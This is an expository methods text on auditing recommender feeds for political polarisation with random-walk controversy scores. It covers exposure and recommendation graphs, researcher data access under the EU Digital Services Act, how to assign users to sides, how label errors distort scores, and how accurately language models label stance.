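An auditor can record a user's feed if the user agrees. But the first step of a walk on an exposure graph leads from that user to a post's author, and the next step depends on what the feed showed that author, which an outside auditor rarely knows. The auditor can do without this information only for hubs, because the walk stops there.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, built an exposure graph from live Twitter feeds. They used data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 806 US residents in February 2023, which captured each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same time. The feeds contained posts from 63,400 accounts. Even if every participant had been among those accounts, the researchers would have had feeds for only 1.3 per cent of them. Almost any random walk would therefore have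 stopped at the first ordinary author it reached, because the data did not include that author's feed.

One way around the gap is to assume that an unobserved author sees roughly what participants on the same side see. The auditor then needs only averages for each side. Let *h* be the share of posts in side X's feeds that come from X's hubs, *s* the share from ordinary users in X and *c* the share from ordinary users in Y. If *a* and *b* are the chances that walks from X and Y end at their own side's hubs, then

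*a* = *h* + *s* *a* + *c*(1 − *b*)

A matching equation holds for Y, and the two equations together give *a*, *b* and the score. This is a proposal, and its weak point is the assumption, because people who post often enough to appear in others' feeds may have quite different feeds from people who mostly read. An auditor could test for this by comparing the feeds of frequent and infrequent posters within the panel.

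Another option is to stop each walk after one step, most obviously by keeping only the walks that have reached a hub. For two sides that mirror each other, the score is then (*h* − *o*) / (*h* + *o*), where *o* is the share of posts from the other side's hubs. In the earlier invented example, a change of ranking raised the full score from 0.50 to 0.64. The one-step score rises only from 0.75 to 0.78, because it does not count the cut in posts by ordinary users on the other side.

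A better one-step measure is the share of posts from the user's own side, which rises from 70 to 80 per cent in the same example. It measures exposure segregation directly, without the authors' own feeds. It requires knowing which side every author is on, or at least the side for a representative sample of posts. It can't capture indirect contact, as when a user sees few opponents but many moderates whose own feeds are mixed.

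A two-way graph keeps some of that indirect structure, because each walk returns to a participant whose feed the auditor has. Efstratiou and colleagues built a similar graph by drawing edges from participants to the accounts whose posts appeared in their feeds, then linking any two participants who had seen the same account. They balanced the sample by matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. Partisan assortativity, which is positive when linked participants tend to share a political leaning, was 0.15 for the chronological feeds and 0.06 for the algorithmic ones, so algorithmic ranking was associated with less partisan sorting.

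The way they linked participants may explain part of that gap. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the algorithmic ones. Linking everyone who saw it joins about 6 per cent of all possible pairs for the chronological feeds and 23 per cent for the algorithmic ones. A single account shown to nearly half the sample can therefore make the two sides look well mixed. A walk on the original two-way graph is less sensitive to this, because the average participant's algorithmic feed contained 47 accounts, and a walk that weights them equally would step to Musk's account only about 2 per cent of the time.

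A low score is also weak evidence that the contact between the two sides is good. Efstratiou and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed gave more visibility to accounts that posted more agitating content and to accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. News organisations were among the accounts that lost the most visibility. If users see more of the other side because the feed shows them that side's provocateurs, RWC may fall without users noticing any improvement.

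### Walking from item to item

Researchers have gone further with recommendation graphs, where an auditor can follow the suggested items without knowing anything about users. Dash and colleagues applied the idea to three film services. Their crawlers started from one film, collected every film suggested on its page, then visited those pages, and continued until no new films appeared. They stayed logged out and used one internet address to limit personalisation. The crawls took about two weeks and produced these graphs:

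| Service | Films | Recommendation edges | Genre assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 172,582 | 1,463,966 | 0.15 |
| Netflix DVD rental | 24,016 | 166,232 | 0.07 |
| Google Play | 2,143 | 40,663 | 0.40 |

Genre assortativity is higher when films mostly lead to others of the same genre. On Google Play, films in seven genres, including comedy and horror, almost always led to others of the same genre.

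Dash and colleagues then simulated users as random walkers. At each step a walker either followed a suggestion or, with a fixed probability, jumped to a random film. Walks began at popular films and lasted 400 steps. The researchers compared how evenly groups of walkers encountered the different genres. Google Play separated the walkers most and IMDb least. On all three services, walkers saw a wider range of genres when they ignored more of the suggestions.

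Netflix had the lowest assortativity, which suggests the most varied recommendations. It exposed walkers to more variety than IMDb on walks of up to about 200 steps, but IMDb then overtook it and was ahead at 400. Few people click through 200 films, so an auditor who simulates browsing should choose a realistic walk length before looking at the results. Walkers who always chose the top suggestion also saw more variety than those who picked one at random, so the assumption about how people click can change the finding even when the recommendations stay the same.

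Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, applied random walks to material that was more political. They labelled each video as harmful or neutral and gave it a fixed number of suggestions, with higher positions at least as likely to be clicked as lower ones. A harmful video's segregation score is the average number of steps a walk starting there takes to reach a neutral video. If every harmful video has the same chance *q* of leading to a neutral one, the score is 1/*q*, so a chance of one in five gives a score of 5. The whole graph's score is the highest score among its harmful videos.

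Unlike RWC, this score uses no hubs. It also counts movement in only one direction, because the researchers saw no harm in a viewer staying among neutral videos. An auditor equally worried about both sides would need to calculate it in both directions.

The YouTube data came from an earlier study with 330,925 videos and about 2.5 million recommendations. Fabbri and colleagues merged three categories, "alt-right", "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web", into the harmful group and kept videos with at least 10,000 views, or 100,000 for a smaller set of graphs. In the smaller graphs, the worst video had a score of 589 with five suggestions per video, 719 with ten and 328 with twenty. The larger graphs gave almost the same figures, but in both sets the score varied more than twofold with the number of suggestions per video, which the researchers had chosen.

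The researchers then replaced suggestions of harmful videos with neutral ones, keeping each list's estimated relevance at 90 per cent or more of the original. Ten replacements cut the worst score by over 40 per cent on the graphs with five suggestions, and 50 replacements cut it by nearly 80 per cent on those with ten. Four graphs built from news articles labelled reliable or unreliable had initial worst scores between 30 and 335. In the most segregated one, four replacements cut the worst score by more than 80 per cent.

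These results don't show how YouTube's own recommender performed, because the researchers generated the recommendations themselves. They trained a standard recommendation method on simulated jumps between videos and built new lists from its predictions. For the news graphs, they used the similarity of the articles' texts. The experiments test a method of repair on realistic data, but an audit would need the lists that the platform displayed. The worst-case scores assume that viewers never search for something else. If one click in ten went to a random video in the smaller YouTube collection, where 52 per cent were neutral, a walk would take at most about 19 steps on average to reach a neutral video, compared with a worst score of 719 for ten suggestions.

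### How the edges differ by platform

X is the closest platform to the setting Garimella and colleagues designed RWC for. Accounts are the natural nodes, and a repost (formerly a retweet) usually signals agreement, while replies and quotes often signal disagreement. Since 2024, the public hasn't been able to see who liked a post, which removes another possible signal of approval. A graph built from reposts will probably give a higher score than one built from replies to the same posts. Neither graph shows how often the feed inserted posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

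On YouTube the natural nodes are videos, or the channels that publish them. The public can read comments but can't see who watched or liked a video, and a comment may be praise or abuse. An auditor can build a recommendation graph from the lists of suggested videos, but a score on that graph measures the separation between groups of videos rather than groups of viewers. To say anything about viewers, the auditor would need their watch histories. Grouping videos by channel makes the hubs easier to interpret but hides differences among a channel's videos.

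TikTok's main feed chooses the next video based on the viewer's history as well as the current video, so two people who have just watched the same clip may be shown different videos next. An item-to-item graph would mix many users' feeds into links that no single user experienced. A bipartite graph linking users to the videos they were shown fits better. Duets and other features for responding to someone's video are unreliable signs of agreement because many people use them to mock or rebut the original.

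Reddit organises discussion into communities and ranks posts partly by votes. An upvote is perhaps the closest thing Reddit has to an endorsement, but the site publishes vote totals, not voters' names. The public record of who interacted with whom consists mainly of replies, and people often reply because they disagree. If the auditor has assigned sides in advance and most replies cross between them, RWC can be negative even when the discussion is bitterly divided. Accounts can serve as nodes in a reply graph, but communities or posts may be better nodes for studying Reddit's suggestions.

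Bluesky resembles Twitter but publishes far more of its data. In *Bluesky*, Quelle (2024) analysed follows, likes, reposts and replies for five million users. Users formed two clear clusters of like-minded people on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but the news sources they linked to showed no evidence of polarisation, so the result again depended on what was measured. Accounts are suitable nodes for a graph, and reposts and likes can both serve as approximate signs of approval. Because Bluesky users can also build feeds for others to subscribe to, an auditor has to specify which feed is being audited. Quelle found many such feeds but limited use of them.

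### Getting the data in 2026

The main legal route to platform data in Europe is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the European Union. Paragraph 12 of the article gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform, while paragraph 4 lets researchers who meet stricter conditions apply for non-public data (European Commission, 2025).

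Public data alone can support interaction graphs and sometimes follow graphs, but not an exposure graph, because a list of public posts doesn't include who saw them. The list may also be incomplete. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one test account on Instagram and one on TikTok around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded over 4,000 recommended posts, then looked for them through the platforms' research interfaces. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to about 83 per cent of the accompanying information. Both platforms have since changed what they make available, so these figures may be out of date.

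Bekavac and Mayer found that posts were missing systematically, which is a bigger problem than random loss. If the gaps fall more heavily on one side's accounts, a score built from the remaining posts will be wrong, and more data from the same interface won't correct it. Identifiers are also a problem. TikTok's interface accepts the number in a video's web address, so an auditor can look up a post from a recorded feed. Meta's interface replaces the original identifiers with its own, and Bekavac and Mayer had to match posts partly by hand. Doing that for a full exposure graph would be a great deal of work.

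Researchers have also struggled to get access to platform data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) surveyed 180 researchers, and most of those who had applied for public data had been turned down or heard nothing. A German project that tracks applications had recorded 46 by July 2026, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Researchers report their cases voluntarily, and the project's coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher.

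The European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researcher access, and has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta give researchers inadequate access to public data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the organisation Democracy Reporting International access to public data without a quota until the end of June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The Commission's decision on X also confirms that platforms can't use contracts to ban qualified researchers from scraping (automatically copying) public pages (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). Researchers can use scraping to build a recommendation graph when a platform's suggestions appear on public pages.

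Paragraph 4 is the route to a true exposure graph, because the data it covers include personalised recommendation histories, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the Irish regulator decides for most large platforms. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Four months later regulators had still approved none, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) wrote up in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that they requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026.

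An applicant could ask for less than a complete log. Pseudonymous viewers, authors and impression counts would be enough to run the walks. Totals by side and hub status would be enough for the averaged equations given earlier, and would expose far less about individuals. However, the platform would then have to assign sides and hubs by the auditor's rules, and the auditor would need a way to check this. No regulator has yet ruled on a request of this kind.

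Until such access works, an auditor can collect feeds from users. People can donate the records that platforms must give them under European data-protection law, or install a browser extension that copies their feed as they scroll. Donated watch histories suit a two-way graph, but some of the posts may have disappeared by the time the auditor collects them. Extensions capture posts as they appear and can record their order, but most miss what people see in a phone app. Both methods support one-step measures and two-way graphs. They could support a full exposure graph only if participants also wrote most of the posts that other participants saw, as might happen in a small community.

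Volunteers are unlikely to resemble the platform's users overall. In the Twitter data that Efstratiou and colleagues used, 77 per cent of participants leaned left, so the researchers had to discard more than half of the sample to balance the sides. The matched sample was large enough to compare widely shown accounts but would provide little data on less popular ones. An auditor building a two-way graph should recruit enough people on each side from the start.

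Automated test accounts avoid the privacy problem and let the auditor repeat a session under controlled conditions. They suit recommendation graphs and one-step measures for a specified kind of user. Several accounts can also form a two-way graph, but its structure will partly reflect the behaviour the auditor programmed. Test accounts can't support walks through authors, because ordinary authors' feeds remain hidden. *Evaluating recommender systems* raises the ethical concern that real people may end up interacting with fake accounts. An auditor can reduce this risk by having the accounts watch without posting or replying.

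Open protocols, such as the one behind Bluesky, offer the most complete interaction and follow graphs. An auditor can use the follows and the times of posts to work out which posts a chronological feed would have offered each user. But the public record doesn't include who opened the app, which feed they chose or how far they scrolled, so an exposure graph of Bluesky would still need recordings from users or logs from whoever runs the feed.

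## Dividing users into sides

RWC requires users to be divided into two sides, which can be done by running a partitioning algorithm on the network or by using information about what users think. The choice of method changes what the score measures, and assigning users to the wrong side can change the score as much as changing the feed does.

### Sides taken from the network

METIS, the algorithm that Garimella and colleagues used, divides any graph into two groups of nearly equal size while cutting few edges, whether or not the users disagree. Garimella and colleagues ran it on retweet graphs for #russia_march, about protests after the death of the Russian politician Boris Nemtsov, and for #sxsw, about a conference in Texas. The first graph had two visible clusters and the second had only one, but METIS split both. Comparison with randomised networks, covered in the next section, helps to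 identify such meaningless divisions.

*Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015), the first version of the work that introduced RWC, checked its METIS partitions against spectral clustering, label propagation and a third type of method. The results did not differ significantly, and METIS gave the cleanest division to the eye. The paper also reports that sampled tweets from each side seemed to capture the controversy, but calls this evidence anecdotal. An auditor could make this check stricter by asking readers to sort sampled posts without knowing which side they came from.

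Communities detected in a network sometimes match users' opinions well. *Evaluating the Relationship Between News Source Sharing and Political Beliefs* (2023) applied a community-detection algorithm to a retweet network of 114,673 users. Of the 440 communities it found, the largest two held 75 per cent of the users, and one leaned centre-right and the other centre-left. However, *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (2025) notes that some communities in retweet networks contain hubs from both camps. If such a community were treated as one side, a random walk from one party leader's followers to the rival leader would count as staying on the same side.

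Splitting users into two sides of equal size also causes a problem when one camp is much larger than the other. If 900 of 1,000 users oppose a policy and 100 support it, METIS has to put about 400 opponents on the supporters' side. The score then depends largely on how the opponents connect to each other.

### Sides taken from opinions

An auditor can instead label users by party registration, survey answers, the accounts they follow or the stance they express in their posts. RWC then measures how separated users with different opinions are in the network, rather than how far the network splits along whatever line a partitioning algorithm found.

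Suppose a platform has two languages and two parties, with each party's supporters and hubs spread evenly over both languages. Half of all posts come from hubs. The old feed takes 90 per cent of each user's posts from their own language and ignores party. Under the formula given earlier for a feed with two mirrored sides, its RWC is 0.67 if the sides are languages and 0 if they are parties. A new feed takes 90 per cent from the user's own party and ignores language. An auditor who reruns the partitioning algorithm will probably get parties instead of languages as the sides, and the score will still be 0.67. If the auditor uses party labels for both feeds, the score rises from 0 to 0.67.

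An auditor needs opinion labels to show that a feed separates left from right. Partitioning the graph is still useful alongside the labels, because it can reveal a division that the auditor didn't think to label.

### A walk that uses information about users

Emamgholizadeh, Nourizade and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Quantifying Controversy of Social Network Debates Using Attributed Networks*, proposed a biased random walk that takes users' attributes into account, such as the hashtags they use. The method works as follows:

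1. A community-detection algorithm divides the network into two communities.
2. Each user gets a list of numbers based on their hashtags, their position in the network, or both. These numbers place users in a space, and each community has a central point in it.
3. A walk starts with a supply of energy, which is larger if the user is close to the two centres.
4. Each step uses up energy. The cost is higher if the next user is far from the other community's centre, deep inside their own community, or has few edges leading out of it.
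5. The walk ends when the energy runs out. The score is the average depth that walks reach in the opposing community, as a share of the greatest possible depth.

A low value therefore indicates controversy, the reverse of RWC. To test how attributes affect the score, the researchers took a network of 1,216 Persian-language Twitter accounts from the time of Iran's fuel-price protests in November 2019 and replaced users' hashtag lists with those of other users picked at random. The score barely moved until about 70 per cent of users had someone else's hashtags, but it was about eight times its original value once everyone did. RWC would not have changed, because the test altered neither the edges nor the communities.

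Emamgholizadeh and colleagues also compared the biased walk with RWC on the twenty hashtags from the original RWC study, labelling the ten most divided graphs as controversial. Both measures classified half of the topics correctly, no better than chance. They report that RWC averaged 0.64 for both the controversial topics and the others, whereas in the original study it separated the two groups well. They used the RWC inventors' published code with its default of 100 walks. Sampling error from so few walks is large for one graph but should mostly average out over ten, so it probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. Before auditing a feed, it is worth checking that one's own code can reproduce known results.

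Their other test was more favourable to the biased walk. They expected Persian Twitter to be more divided in November 2019, when protests were nationwide, than in December, when they were occasional. The version with hashtags gave that order, but RWC gave the reverse, with 0.68 for November and 0.76 for December. This is a single comparison between networks of very different sizes, 718 and 216 accounts, and the researchers inferred the correct order from the protests. The biased walk also leaves the problem of choosing sides unsolved, because it still relies on community detection.

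### Fixing labels before the feed acts

Labels are circular if the auditor infers them from behaviour that the feed has shaped. Suppose a feed assigns each politically indifferent user to the left or the right by coin toss, then draws 80 per cent of the political posts they see from that camp. Users repost a random sample of what they see. A classifier based on reposts would label almost all of them with their assigned camp, so 80 per cent of the political posts they see would appear to come from their own side. With one-step walks, the score would be 0.60. Labels from an earlier survey would be unrelated to the coin toss and would give a score of about 0, because the feed sorted what people saw without separating people who already disagreed.

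*Quantifying Polarization on Twitter* (Darwish, 2020) shows how labels and edges can draw on the same data. The study covered 23 million tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court. Darwish labelled 43 very active users by hand, then spread the labels to users who had retweeted enough tweets from one group and none from the other. A classifier trained on retweeted accounts extended the labels to 128,096 users. A modified RWC was above 0.96 on a graph that linked users by the similarity of the accounts they retweeted, and above 0.86 on a graph based on hashtags.

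The labels were accurate, matching manual labels for 96 of the 100 users checked. But the second stage could not label anyone who had retweeted both camps, so it selected people who did not cross the divide. Darwish acknowledged that the method favours vocal users with strong views, and scores were indeed higher with labels from that stage alone than after the classifier had added more people.

An audit should label each user's side before the feed under test begins, and use the same labels for the audited feed and the baseline feed. An experiment should assign the labels before randomly allocating users to a feed. Any difference between the two scores then comes from the edges in the graph. If someone changes their mind during the audit, the auditor can keep the original label for the main score and report the change separately.

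If an auditor relabels users every month, changes in group membership can look like changes in the feed. *Polarization dynamics* (2024) applied a two-community model to US election retweets from one week in May 2020 and another in June. It named the communities after the presidential candidates they contained, and studied the users who had moved from one to the other. The auditor would have to separate such moves from the effect of a new ranking.

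When a feed has run for years, no behaviour on the platform predates it, so party registration or a survey is a better source of labels. The feed affects these less directly than it affects reposts. If only platform behaviour is available, labels based on behaviour from before the comparison at least contain the same distortion for both feeds.

A similar problem arises when a language model both runs the feed and labels the users. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political bias in two encyclopedias, avoided ideology scores from language models because the categories used to judge the models under study would then depend partly on those same models. Instead, it matched experts' ratings of political parties to 6,846 politicians. An auditor of a feed could label politicians who are hubs in the same way, but not ordinary users.

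### What label errors do to the score

Suppose the sides are equal in size and mirror each other, and *a* is the share of walks that end at own-side hubs. The auditor puts a fraction *e* of ordinary users on the wrong side, at random with respect to their position in the network. Of the users labelled X, a share 1 − *e* belong there, and their walks end at X's hubs with probability *a*. The rest belong to Y, and their walks end at X's hubs with probability 1 − *a*. The auditor therefore observes

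*a*′ = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)

RWC is 2*a* − 1 in this case, so the observed score is

2*a*′ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*)(2*a* − 1)

If an auditor mislabels users at rate *e*, the measured score is the true score multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If the auditor also mislabels hubs at that rate, and walks reach all of a side's hubs equally often, the multiplier is (1 − 2*e*)².

| Share mislabelled | True score | Observed, users mislabelled | Observed, users and hubs mislabelled |
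|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

With only ten hubs per side, mislabelling even one can distort the score more than the table suggests. If one mislabelled hub on each side receives 30 per cent of that side's finished walks, the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and a true score of 0.60 comes out as 0.24. Researchers should check the hubs by hand, which is feasible with only twenty.

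Label errors can also create a false finding of amplification. Suppose a new feed encourages people to post more about politics but does not change whose posts they see. The extra text lowers the classifier's error rate from 0.20 to 0.10, which raises the observed score from 0.36 to 0.48, so the feed seems to have increased division. Fixed labels prevent this because the error rate is then the same for both feeds.

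An auditor who knows *e* can correct the observed score by dividing it by 1 − 2*e*, but this also magnifies random error, by two-thirds when *e* is 0.20. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) studied a related quantity called homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. In samples of 3,000 people with 20 per cent of labels wrong, estimates of homophily on a scale from −1 to 1 were too low by 0.35 on average. A correction removed nearly all of this bias but made the estimates more variable, and the paper recommends accepting that trade-off at this error rate.

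The simple factor fails when errors depend on network position. Suppose that walks from 80 per cent of the users on each side always end at their own hubs, and walks from the other 20 per cent always end at the opposing hubs. The true score is 0.60. A classifier that relies on network connections might put those 20 per cent on the wrong side. Every walk would then end on the side to which its starting user was assigned, and the score would be 1. If the same number of errors were random, the score would be 0.36. *Going beyond accuracy* (2020) makes the general point that bias in homophily comes from errors that are correlated between connected people, and that a classifier's accuracy on individuals is not a reliable guide to that bias. An auditor should therefore count the mislabelled users and also check whether their connections are unusual.

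### How accurately language models label stance

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations, each with a human label of favour, against or neutral. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 matched 78.5 per cent of the English labels and 74.7 per cent of the Chinese ones. Claude Sonnet 5 matched 74.8 and 72.5 per cent.

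These figures understate how well the models would work for RWC, because most of the errors on the Chinese conversations involved the neutral label. GPT-5.6 confused favour with against in only 35 conversations, or 1.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5 in 3.9 per cent, and the cheaper Qwen3.8-Flash in 17.9 per cent. If an auditor using these models swapped users' sides at the same rates, a true score of 0.60 would come out as 0.58, 0.55 and 0.39 respectively. An auditor should therefore check how often a classifier swaps the sides, because overall accuracy does not show this.

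RWC also needs labels for people rather than texts. Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PolitiSky24*, labelled Bluesky users' stances towards Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. For each user and candidate, their system retrieved the five posts most supportive of the candidate and the five most opposed, and a language model classified the user's overall stance. The best model agreed with human experts 81 per cent of the time. It was right for 91 per cent of users who opposed a candidate, 76 per cent of supporters and 67 per cent of those who were neither. It mislabelled 19 per cent of this last group as supporters, often because they had reported good news about a candidate without endorsing the candidate. The users the experts judged had posted selected hashtags and may express clearer opinions than most.

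Accuracy also depends on what people write about. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o guess the party of 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated it in their profiles. The F1 score (0.5 for guessing between two equal groups, 1 for a perfect result) was 0.75 from their political arguments and 0.69 from their arguments on other subjects. On both the debating site and Reddit, sport and music gave weaker clues than religion or economics. On single texts where the model reported its lowest confidence, it did no better than chance, so users who seldom discuss politics are especially likely to be put on the wrong side.

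Other errors have a consistent direction. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three small models 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5 per cent expressed opposition. The models found opposition in only 28 to 44 per cent under a neutral prompt, and labelled too many tweets as taking no stance. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, found that models up to GPT-4o tended to see opposition where a text mentioned the subject directly, but to answer "none" where the stance was implicit. Fifteen techniques, including worked examples, retrieval of background information and debate between models, often replaced one error with the other. A feed that changes how directly people write could therefore change their labels even if their opinions stay the same.

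An auditor who checks only the totals can miss such problems. On a different task, one of Kotte's models labelled 43 per cent of tweets as hate speech, exactly the true share, but it missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the rest. An auditor could likewise get the right proportions of left and right while putting many users on the wrong side.

A classifier's accuracy on a test set can also differ from its accuracy on a particular platform. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used a Llama model to place posts on a left-right scale. The model distinguished left from right 98 per cent of the time on one set of political statements and 84.5 per cent on another. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared ideology scores from a language model with scores from two methods based on words or names that signal political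 leaning. For the same people, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09. The study attributes this to the rarity of overtly partisan vocabulary, but two reasonable methods could still divide the same users very differently.

A better check is to have people label a random sample of the platform's own users, including those who rarely post, and count separately for each camp how many users were assigned to the wrong side. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) did something similar for videos, comparing its models' answers with those of three political science students on 500 randomly selected transcripts.

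### Moderates, several camps and opinions on a scale

Many users support neither side or reveal no opinion, and an auditor's treatment of them can determine the result. Suppose a third of users are moderates. Partisans see posts from their own hubs 60 per cent of the time and from moderates 40 per cent of the time, and moderates see both sides' hubs equally. There are three obvious options:

- **Let walks pass through moderates but not start there.** A partisan's walk ends at home with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the score is 0.60.
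- **Delete moderates from the graph.** Partisans are left with only their own hubs, and the score is 1.
- **Put each moderate on a random side.** The average chance of ending at home falls to 0.7, and the score is 0.40.

The first option suits studies of contact between partisans because it keeps the users who connect them. A walk that reaches a neutral hub, such as a news agency, could stop there and count as neither a return nor a crossing. The auditor should then report the share of such walks, since a feed that replaced neutral news with partisan posts would reduce it. Unlabelled users also need care, because dropping everyone who is hard to classify will mostly remove moderates and people who say little about politics, which tends to raise the score.

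Two sides may also be too few. Weidemann (2024) points out in a student project, *Quantifying Multipolar Polarization*, that a two-sided measure suits the United States better than Denmark, where support is spread over about twelve parties. One solution is to compute the share of walks between every pair of parties. Merging parties into two blocs is simpler, but the auditor should fix the blocs in advance, because grouping the parties differently can change the score.

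Splitting an opinion scale in the middle can put two people with almost identical views on opposite sides. In *Social Media Polarization and Echo Chambers in the Context of COVID-19*, Jiang, Ren and Ferrara (2021) instead divided 232,000 US Twitter users into ten equal groups from left to right. They started 10,000 walks in each group and stopped a walk when it reached a highly retweeted account, returned to an account already visited, or had taken ten steps. For each pair of groups, they calculated the probability that a walk had started in one, given that it ended in the other.

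The resulting grid shows an imbalance that a single score would not show. About 80 per cent of retweet walks from the two most right-leaning groups ended in the three most right-leaning groups. Walks from the seven most left-leaning groups spread almost evenly over those seven. In a network of mentions, both clusters were weaker but still visible. An auditor could compare a grid for the audited feed with one for the baseline feed to see which groups the ranking had moved apart.

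Some of the pattern in the retweet walks follows from how Jiang and colleagues labelled users. They began with users who had partisan hashtags in their profiles or repeatedly shared partisan media. They then trained a model on the assumption that people who retweet each other tend to have similar politics, and used it to score everyone else. The mention network is not an independent check, because it counted retweets as mentions. The groups are also relative. Three-quarters of the initially labelled users leaned left, so a user in the middle group was not necessarily a centrist.

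### When most users are on one side

In *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) studied a platform where one camp dominates many debates. They collected all public activity from December 2024 to May 2025, including over a billion posts. They classified 43.7 million English-language posts and found that about 13 per cent were political. For each of ten political topics, they built a network of who reposted whom.

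They divided users into sides in two ways. A language model labelled each user as for, against or neutral, based on up to ten posts the user had written or reposted. Separately, a block model, which groups accounts by their pattern of connections, divided each network into at most five groups. Unlike METIS, it could return a single group. They measured division with the adaptive EI index rather than RWC. This index compares the density of connections within groups with the density between them, and a higher value means more division.

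| Topic | Majority / neutral / minority stance (%) | Index, stance labels | Groups found by block model | Average index between those groups | Platform's dominant stance in each group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine | 59 / 41 / 0 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.84 | 48–80 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 71 / 29 / 1 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.77 | 65–78 |
| Trump administration | 82 / 17 / 1 | 0.74 | 3 | 0.70 | 78–99 |
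| TikTok ban | 24 / 67 / 8 | 0.62 | 1 | – | – |
| AI | 27 / 72 / 2 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.94 | 70–93 |
| Diversity programmes | 53 / 27 / 20 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.78 | 52–83 |

The two methods often disagreed. In the Trump network, the block model found three well-separated groups, but at least 78 per cent of each group opposed Trump. An auditor who used these groups as the sides could have reported a deep division among people who largely agreed. In the TikTok network, the block model found no division, although users with different stances were fairly well separated.

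Salloum and colleagues measured reposts on Bluesky rather than what its feeds showed. Their stance labels also need more validation. They only spot-checked the labels, and found that sarcasm and very short posts caused most of the mistakes.

Label errors are especially harmful when one side is very small. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are on one side and 100 on the other, the hub labels are correct and *a* = *b* = 0.8. If 10 per cent of users on each side are mislabelled, the labelled minority consists of 90 real members and 90 members of the majority. With equal weight for each side, a true score of 0.60 is measured as 0.32, compared with 0.48 when the sides are the same size. With 990 users on one side and 10 on the other, it is measured as 0.07. Wrongly placing users in the neutral group would do less damage.

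Even with perfect labels, a one-sided platform is prone to the lopsided case described earlier, in which *a* = 1 and the score stays above 0.5 although most minority walks end at majority hubs. With *b* = 0.05, the score is 0.51. It drops to 0.34 if 1 per cent of majority walks also cross over, and to 0 if 5 per cent do. Small changes in what the majority sees can therefore affect the score more than any change in what the minority sees.

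Publishing *a* and *b* helps here too. The auditor can also choose an issue that divides the platform's own users. On Bluesky, 20 per cent of users discussing diversity programmes took the minority position, which would provide enough accounts on both sides to run the walks and select the hubs.

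## Correcting for network size, density and hubs

RWC is often well above zero even for a network without two camps, where it should be close to zero. It tends to be higher when a network is small, has few edges, or has a handful of accounts that hold many of the edges. Ali Salloum, Ted Hsuan Yun Chen and Mikko Kivelä showed this in *Separating Polarization from Noise* by shuffling the edges of real Twitter networks, which removes any real division, and scoring them again. For networks with an average degree below four, the shuffled versions still had an average RWC of about 0.45.

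### Eight measures on 203 networks

Salloum, Chen and Kivelä used 183 retweet networks from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election, of which 150 covered single hashtags and 33 covered broader topics such as climate change. They added the twenty hashtag networks from the original RWC study. An average network had about 4,000 accounts and an average degree of 3. The researchers divided each network with METIS and computed eight measures:

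| Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| RWC, ten hubs per side | Walks end at hubs on the side where they started |
| ARWC, 1 per cent of each side as hubs | The same |
| E-I index | Most edges run within the sides |
| Adaptive E-I index | Edges are denser within the sides than between them, allowing for the sides' sizes |
| Modularity | More edges run within the sides than the accounts' degrees would lead one to expect |
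| Boundary polarisation | Accounts on the border connect mainly to accounts deeper inside their own side |
| Betweenness centrality controversy | Edges between the sides carry an unusual share of the network's shortest paths |
| Dipole polarisation | Opinions that spread outwards from each side's hubs stay far apart |

The researchers compared every network with three null models. The loosest kept only the numbers of accounts and edges. A stricter one, the configuration model, also kept each account's degree. The strictest kept all of this and how often accounts of one degree connected to accounts of another. The researchers used METIS to divide each shuffled network into sides again before scoring it.

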